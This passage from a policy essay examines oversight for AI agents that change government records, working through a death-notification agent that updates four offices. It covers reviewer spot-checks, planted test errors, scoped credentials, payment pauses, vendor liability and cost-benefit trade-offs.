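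Network monitoring isn't enough, because it can show that an agent opened an unusual file but not that it refused the wrong claimant. Ten reviewers would be better used to check irreversible actions, cases where records conflict and a random sample of the rest. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on one of NIST's posts, similarly criticizes software that asks permission for every step, calling the result a "pop-up farm".

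An office can test whether its reviewers check the agent's decisions by planting wrong decisions among the real ones and making sure the software never carries out the planted ones. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted mistakes, the office can be about 95% confident that the reviewer would miss fewer than one in ten similar mistakes. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the agent would be less informative, because when a reviewer never disagrees, the reviewer may be careless or the agent may be right.

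### Reporting a death to four offices

Suppose a country has 600,000 deaths a year and wants an agent to report each one to the tax, pensions, benefits and licensing offices. The agent would send about 9,600 updates per working day, four for each of about 2,400 deaths. Families would no longer have to notify each office themselves, and the state would stop pension payments sooner after a death.

The danger is that the agent reports a living person as dead. The US Social Security Administration said in 2025 that it had to correct less than a third of one percent of the death reports it receives. At a rate of 0.3%, this country would wrongly record 1,800 living people as dead each year, or about seven per working day. If only one office makes this mistake, the person can use the other three offices' records to show that she is alive. But if the agent notifies all four within a minute, she loses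 her pension, benefits and driving licence at the same time, and all four offices list her as dead.

At first, the agent reads only the civil registry's own files. It compares the registrar's entry with the birth record and prepares the name, date of birth, identity number and date of death. The registry's usual approvals are enough for this. A second agent may read letters and scanned documents from relatives, but it can pass only fixed fields to the registrar. Only the registrar's confirmed entry can start a report to the other offices.

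The registry's agent then asks each of the four offices whether it has a record under that identity number and whether the name and date of birth match. Because the agent is reading across agencies, a law must permit each of the four links. The agent's credential covers one person and expires after ten minutes. There is no need to tell the registry how much the pension was or to tell the licensing office that the person had one.

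If the details match, the agent asks the offices to mark the person as "reported dead" and pause future payments. Each office also sends a letter to the person's address and tries to phone. The pause ends after 14 days unless an official confirms the death, so an ignored mistake doesn't continue indefinitely. Before the agent makes these changes across agencies, the government should have tested it with false letters, practised stopping it and tried another vendor's model on old death reports.

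The drill without the platform should focus on corrections. If the agent is down for a week, the state overpays some pensions and can recover part of the money later, but a living woman with no income can't wait that long. The government should test whether staff can restore a person's records and payments in all four offices within one day while the platform is off.

Some later steps are impossible or harmful to undo. They include taking overpaid pension back from a bank account, paying a tax refund to the executor of the estate and telling banks about the death. Suppose 5% of deaths need one of these steps and another 2% have details that don't match. People would then need to check 168 cases a day, which would take three reviewers at six minutes a case. Checking all 9,600 daily updates at the same pace would take 160 reviewers.

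### Whether the requirements cost too much

Companies made a version of the cost argument against the June draft of GSA's AI contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA received more than 75 comments. Palantir objected to holding a platform provider to standards for models it does not control. Nvidia warned that the clause could exclude open-weight models, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and couldn't meet the clause's terms. An industry coalition called the requirements burdensome and said contractors could be responsible only for what they control.

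The operator should be responsible for credentials and drills, each agency for the legal basis of its data, and the vendor only for the system it runs. The publisher of a free model can't run a drill in a pensions office, so requiring publishers to do so would exclude free models and remove some of the alternatives that make it possible to switch vendors.

The requirements can also cost more than a small agent saves. Suppose they cost $4 million a year for any agent that changes records across agencies. If the death-reporting agent saves each of the four offices ten minutes per death, it saves 400,000 hours a year, worth $20 million at $50 an hour. An agent that saves 40 minutes on each of 5,000 fishing permits saves only about $167,000 a year, so the agency should keep clerks in charge of those changes instead of spending $4 million on precautions.

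Even the $20 million may overstate what the death-reporting agent is worth. Britain's Tell Us Once service already lets people report a death to most government organisations in one go, without an AI agent. If ordinary software could save $18 million of the $20 million, the agent would add only $2 million, half the cost of the requirements. Critics would then be right that the agent isn't worth its precautions, which would be a reason to withhold its permission to change records rather than drop the precautions.

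The government could still use an agent for the part that ordinary software does badly, such as working out whether "Katherine Jones" and "Kate Evans-Jones" are the same person. The agent would suggest a match to an official, and once the official confirmed it, ordinary software would notify the four offices of the death. The agent would need only read access across agencies, so the government could avoid most of the drawbacks of letting it change records.
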